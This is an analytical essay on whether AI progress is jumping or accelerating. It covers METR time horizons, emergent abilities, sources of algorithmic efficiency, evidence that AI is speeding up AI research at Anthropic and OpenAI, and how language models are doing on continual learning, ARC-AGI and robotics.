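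Neither of the AI trends had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in image recognition, though that trend covered just two years. Two cases can't establish much about AI, but AlexNet shows that a method can change a field without a large jump in benchmark scores.

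Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in growth rate. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. So if AI progress jumps ahead of its trend, it may not return to the old growth rate afterwards.

### Emergent abilities and the 30-step task

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, were nearly useless at arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can forecast them by studying smaller models.

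Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved gradually. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two strict scoring methods.

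If a single mistake ruins a task and mistakes are independent, a model with accuracy *p* at each step completes an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Length of task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 47% | 27 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts success on the 30-step task from about 4% to 74%. This jump doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The last column also shows why time horizons can grow exponentially, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

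But the jump is real for someone who needs all 30 steps done, because a system that succeeds 4% of the time is worthless for most purposes, while one that succeeds 74% of the time may be worth paying for. The formula also can't predict when accuracy will improve. And some jumps remain even with measures that give partial credit. Using such measures, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on certain tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

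Real mistakes aren't independent. If they were, a model's time horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, so the ratio was about one to eleven. Tasks of similar length probably differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making fewer random mistakes would help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always fails may require an ability it doesn't have.

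### A few big ideas or many small ones?

Early studies of AI methods found steady improvement. A 2013 review by Grace, quoted in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered fields that included chess, Go and physics simulation. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 each year.

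In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to work out which ideas were responsible for that progress. They took a small modern transformer, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but the components together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

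They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while the improvements made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. They extrapolated these results to a typical large training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and got the following breakdown.

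| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

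Earlier researchers could have seen a smooth curve even if only a few ideas mattered, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold each year, so a single invention from 2017 can look like new algorithmic progress every year. They illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers scale these models up, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

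The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, and it could be too high because better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The analysis also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. Patel and Han's finding that data explained most of the recent progress in pretraining doesn't contradict this analysis, because their study starts in 2019, when developers already had the transformer.

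Many small ideas can produce a smooth curve too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have made 82 improvements, which cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each improvement increased the speed by about 4% on average, for a total speed-up of 33-fold. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so it also rewards code that makes better use of the chip.

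These two explanations have different implications for the research-first view. Automated researchers could probably find thousands of small improvements quickly, but if the largest gains appear only at large scale, the researchers would have to wait for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Automation could then produce a jump in algorithm quality without an equal jump in AI capabilities.

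### METR's trend and its changes of slope

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later estimates, which show how much models have improved on software tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
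| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

An exponential curve fits the growth in AI time horizons since 2019 well, but the doubling time depends on the starting date. The long-run figure is about seven months, compared with 131 days measured from 2023 (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*) and 89 days measured from 2024 (METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Growth from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take over four years at the slowest of these rates and less than two at the fastest.

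Some of the steepening in the trend came from a change in the test. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

There is still good evidence that growth sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the older trend implied just under 20. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by May Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at around 16. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer increase it so quickly, but there was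 no sign of a slowdown by May.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure precisely how fast AI time horizons are growing. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling about every eight months since GPT-5 if the true figure was 5 hours, or every six weeks if it was 66. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

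Most of the critics' other objections concern the level of the curve, not its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The slope could be affected if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

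Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that range, so it probably overstates the real improvement. The finding can't explain the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, which is above that range.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic because software marks them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Both are right that the graph doesn't show when AI can replace a software engineer. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

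OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. That is a rapid improvement in usefulness, but from a much lower level than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the research tasks eight months after Opus 4.6 had passed the 12-hour mark on METR's tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

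Progress on the ECI has also sped up. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. By AI Impacts' standard, this was a change in the rate of progress, not a jump. After two years at the faster rate, the leading model would be about 14 points above the old trend, which is less than two years of progress at the old rate.

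It is less clear whether the slope changed again in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Marcus, relying on a graph by Naam, says Mythos was close to the ECI trend. With so few models since then, both readings are reasonable.

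The ECI is smooth partly because of averaging. If models jumped from 0% to 100% overnight on each of 100 tests, but at different times, the average would rise steadily. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much, so a straight line on the ECI doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate. The index is more useful for judging whether a new model is unusual compared with recent ones.

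### When a smooth curve brings a sudden change

Progress can be continuous and still too fast for anyone to adjust to. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. Tom Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

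Gradual improvement can also cause a sudden change when it removes the last obstacle. If AI can do 19 of the 20 tasks in a job, the employer still needs a person. When it learns the twentieth, the employer may no longer need one, even though the average score across the tasks has risen by only five points. Similarly, if a small drop in cost makes an AI cheaper than a worker, employers could go from not using it at all to using it widely.

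Changes like these are sometimes predictable. In 1910, someone trying to guess when planes would overtake ships across the Atlantic would have learned little from the speed of planes, because the obstacle was range. For AGI, the equivalent of range is whichever necessary ability is furthest behind, such as learning a job over several months. The ECI and METR's software tasks hardly measure that ability, so neither curve would help much in predicting the year AI acquires it.

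## Is AI already speeding up AI research as a whole?

Public test scores can show that AI is improving faster, but not whether AI is the cause. The best evidence about the cause comes from inside the companies that build AI. People who say AI is speeding up AI research may mean that researchers write code faster, that models' scores on checkable tests rise faster, or that AI improves faster in every domain. There is strong evidence of faster coding and fairly good evidence of faster gains on tests at one company, Anthropic, but there is little evidence of faster improvement in every domain.

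### Faster coding

AI may have been slowing good programmers down as recently as early 2025, when experienced developers in a METR trial took 19% longer on tasks if they could use AI. Newer tools seem to speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but by then the trial no longer worked well because developers were leaving out some of the tasks AI was best at, which makes AI look less useful than it is. One developer told METR (2026) about avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, for fear of having to do them by hand.

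By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In July METR (2026) used Anthropic's extra code to estimate how much more its researchers were getting done. If AI's code was as valuable as human code, each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. With AI helping more on low-stakes code, the estimate was 2.33 to 2.66 times. But AI's code may be more than twice as wordy, and some of it does jobs nobody would have bothered with before. METR considers code that people produce 20 times faster but that is worth only 5–20% as much, and at 5% the lower value cancels out the extra speed.

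Even a real gain in coding speed produces a much smaller gain in AI progress, as Amdahl's law implies. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### How much research AI can do unaided

Anthropic rates Claude's part in its research on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but hadn't reached AL5 in any area, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic based the measurements on about 15,000 tasks from July (iProfesional's *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%*).

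The share has risen rapidly, but 26% is still modest. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

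In November OpenAI reported that agents' success rate without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks mentioned earlier. The results varied widely by kind of work. The figures below draw partly on TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

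| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise overstates the improvement in the models if researchers have learned what agents are good at, and understates it if they now hand over harder tasks.

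This unevenness is a serious obstacle to full automation. An experiment might require an agent to build a training environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results. If success at each step were independent of success at the others, the agent would complete all four without help about 5% of the time. Perfect success at monitoring would raise this only to 6%, while perfect success at building the environment would raise it to 16%.

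In practice, people take over when an agent fails. If the four steps normally take equal time and people redo only the failures, people still do about half the work, so the experiment can go at most twice as fast. Even if agents became perfect at the other three steps, their 29% success rate at building environments would limit the speed-up to 5.6 times. The date of full automation therefore depends much more on the kinds of work agents do worst than on their average performance. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort.

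These success rates are also weak evidence of who chooses what to study. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output in August. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

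AI's judgement may be improving quickly, though. The Next Web describes an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme, but a lot of research consists of choosing next steps.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

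None of these figures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR addressed that question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, including figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, and test scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

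METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

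The unreleased models made a difference, since an earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

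Other choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's range across different analyses as 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

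OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. However, this comparison is with a public trend, not OpenAI's own past. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so either Anthropic gets much more out of its agents or something else explains part of Anthropic's faster progress.

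### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI. METR first considered other causes, and was confident that the most obvious one, faster growth in training compute, hadn't occurred. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. The rest of its reasoning is confidential.

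Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe the missing material only in general terms, but it included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, although they can see the test scores behind the 1.9 figure.

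Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

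METR could be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if AECI misses improvements that matter in the real world. METR could be overestimating it if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The most important caveat for AGI timelines is that AECI covers well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

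### What a doubling would require

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this project. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by about ten times. The calculation starts from growth in effective compute:

1. Suppose software normally supplies 60% of the growth and training compute supplies 40%. If total growth doubles while the contribution from compute stays the same, software has to supply 160% of the old total, or 2.7 times as much as before.
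2. Better software requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by 2.7², or about 7 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate after several months is ten times.

Ten times the labour here means researchers who do everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a large team has to coordinate and some steps can't start until others are finished.

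In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with the calculation. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

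A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with how researchers describe their work. They told METR that AI mainly assists them, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If researchers still did a fifth of their old work at the old speed, they couldn't be more than five times as productive. A threefold gain is easier to believe, and in the same calculation, before allowing for harder ideas, it would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That happens to match METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models.

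### Harder ideas and scarce chips

If Garicano and Imas are right that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. Suppose research output must double each time software efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace (the case where r, the measure of feedback described earlier, equals 1). If efficiency used to double once a year, research output also had to double each year.

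For efficiency to double twice a year instead, AI first has to double research output. Output then has to quadruple every year to maintain that pace. Hiring and new chips still only double it each year, so AI's multiplier has to rise from two to four over the first year. Acceleration is therefore more demanding when new ideas get harder to find, but still possible. METR has found no strongly diminishing returns so far, but one year of data is not enough to settle this, especially because Anthropic's models are approaching maximum scores on many of the tests.

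Compute for experiments may be a more immediate limit, and OpenAI's data suggest that chips are scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips devoted to them in one set of training jobs fell by 59%. Within a week, researchers were using about 85% of the freed capacity for other work, as one would expect if they had plenty of experiments waiting.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. Respondents evidently value the agents highly, and they value a given share of their team's compute more than the same share of its staff.

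The main reply is that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. *METR Time Horizons* similarly argues that time horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025 than compute did, because companies found that reinforcement learning could produce large gains from a small part of their training budget. METR didn't see a shortage of experiment compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

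Cotra's calculation already allows for some shortage of compute, which is why seven times the labour produces only 2.7 times the software progress. The evidence so far fits this kind of limit, where more labour still helps but each increase adds less. The same evidence doesn't rule out a stricter limit once AI has made most other steps fast. OpenAI thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

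### Real work and other domains

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on tests. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

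Naam's point about the level is convincing. The claim mentioned earlier, that the real horizons are also growing far more slowly, depends more on the choice of 80%. METR's time-horizon method assumes that the log-odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length. Applying the same assumption to OpenAI's two sets of success rates gives roughly these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
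|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the length of task agents complete half the time doubled in about five months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% estimates are very rough because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, they show how Naam could find slow growth in the same period that OpenAI's success rates doubled. Reliability matters more when agents work alone, but the 50% figure may be a better guide to how much they help a researcher who checks the results.

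OpenAI's data cover real work, so they are some evidence that AI's gains extend beyond tests. But the work is all AI research, much of it programming. No comparable record shows whether AI has started improving faster at law, management or nursing. Earlier experiments found that gains from training in formal subjects carried over only partly to other fields, so faster progress on checkable tests doesn't guarantee faster progress elsewhere. METR is also more uncertain about broader and less well-specified tasks.

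Revenue offers a crude check, because customers pay for AI that is useful in many kinds of work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This may not reflect an acceleration across the economy, because combined growth would have sped up even if OpenAI and Anthropic had each kept growing at the same rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

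## Are language models overcoming their known weaknesses?

Test scores and revenue could keep rising while language models still lacked something AGI requires. Critics have suggested several missing abilities, including learning on the job, learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar problems, understanding the physical world and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. If developers can fix these weaknesses with more compute, extra training or better software around the models, the current paradigm may be enough for AGI, but needing a new architecture would support the critics.

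### Learning after deployment

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run. An accountant who finds out in March that a client always sends receipts late still knows it in June. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment, so developers have to store such lessons elsewhere or find a safe way to change the weights.

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
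|---|---|---|
| Learning within the context window | The text the model can see while it works | The lesson disappears when the text does |
| External memory | Notes that software saves and shows the model later | The model has to write a useful note and find it again |
| Further training | The weights, in occasional updates | Old skills may suffer, and old safety tests may no longer apply |
| A network that keeps learning during use | Some of the weights, all the time | Most published tests use small models |

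*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several of these methods by turning ordinary benchmarks into sequences in which new subjects appear, facts change and an agent's work carries over from one attempt to the next. Rewriting the model's prompt improved performance quickly at each stage but worsened it on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, though unreliable rewards could disrupt it. An AI might need to combine methods to learn a whole job the way an employee does.

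Catastrophic forgetting may be less of an obstacle than critics feared. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six models further on text from after their original data ended, and five of them also got better at questions about the earlier period. Much of the older research trained networks on unrelated batches of data one after another, whereas this year's articles keep mentioning last year's facts. But learning new facts from text is much easier than getting better at a job through practice.

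Companies also have a reason not to change a model's weights after release. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact file, so a hospital that approved a model in January would be using an unapproved one as soon as the weights changed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as a bigger drawback than the computing required, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file. One of the eight steps in its argument is still unresolved.

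The most ambitious work changes the architecture. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as learning processes nested inside one another. An ordinary language model has roughly two kinds of memory, the text in its context window and its frozen weights. The resulting design, HOPE, has a range of memories that update at different rates. If, for example, one part updated every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, the first could follow a conversation while the second kept only what stayed useful. HOPE also learns how to change its own update rule.

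Follow-up work has extended the idea but has not shown that it works at scale. *Dynamic Nested Hierarchies* (2025) lets the number of levels grow from two to five, but its largest model has 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many in 2020. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the approach to images. For now, notes and long context windows are better proven, but neither is equivalent to learning a job over several months.

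### Learning from few examples

A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's inefficiency, because the child also learns by seeing and touching, and Llama 3 can answer more questions about law and chemistry than any 13-year-old. Even so, few researchers doubt that people learn language from far less text.

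In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. Better designs have improved the results, but the winning models are far less capable than commercial ones.

A specialised model can need far less data in a narrow domain. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and generating the answers took just over four hours on a single chip. But Cognizant had designed the network around the puzzles' two-dimensional layout, so people had supplied much of the knowledge that a general model gets from data. The model also solved only about 17% of the harder puzzles in version 2.

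A large model that needed trillions of words for its first training can still learn a new task quickly afterwards. The latest ARC benchmark measures the efficiency of this later learning by counting how many actions a player takes to master an unfamiliar game.

### Unfamiliar problems and the ARC tests

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use coloured-grid puzzles, and the third uses unfamiliar games. Players have to explore, work out the goal, build an internal model of how the game behaves and plan a series of actions (Chollet, 2026). The games avoid language and outside knowledge, which should make it harder to succeed by recalling facts.

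Each version has lasted a much shorter time than the one before.

| Version | Released | Landmark score | Time from release | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | o3, 87.5% in December 2024 | About 5 years | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2% in June 2026 | 15 months | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% in September 2026 | Under 6 months | 100% |

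Making models bigger barely raised their scores on version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024 despite using vastly more training compute. Scores rose sharply only after OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and o3 needed an enormous amount of computing per puzzle to reach 87.5%. Most of the recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

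On version 3, the best models scored below 1% in the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

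By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing out the rules of each game in its own compact notation and using them to plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The roughly 500 human testers were members of the public, so this doesn't show that Astra learns games faster than skilled players. But ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won.

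Much of the gain came from the custom setup mentioned earlier, which keeps a model's reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the context window fills up. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The scores for the standard setup below are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
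| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as long as they are available to all of a company's customers and weren't designed for ARC. Better software can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September even with the standard setup.

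Training aimed at this kind of game may explain part of that rise, because developers could study the public games from March onwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it only tied with two other models. When one of Ning's games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

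Language models have therefore largely overcome the weakness that ARC measured, apparently through extra training and better software. The result also weakens the claim that they can't build world models, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

### The physical world

In early 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta compared language models with the kind of video-based world model that LeCun favours by showing both the same pairs of videos. One video in each pair broke a law of physics, for example by making a hidden object vanish. The researchers measured how far each video departed from the predictions of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. On a test called IntPhys, the impossible video produced the larger error 98% of the time. Language-based models that could process video, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than guessing.

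This favours LeCun's approach, but the language models had to answer in words, whereas V-JEPA only had to produce a larger prediction error for impossible videos than for possible ones. On IntPhys 2, a harder test from later that year, most models scored close to chance and people were nearly perfect. The language models in both studies are also very old now.

Newer language models have improved a lot at controlling robots. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat most robot-specific systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 could also do some physical tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. If outside tests confirm these results, they would be good evidence that general training carries over to robot control.

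Language models still have serious trouble using robot hands. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. A separate program kept the robot balanced, and each model got five practice runs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months older. All nine models could steer the robot around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

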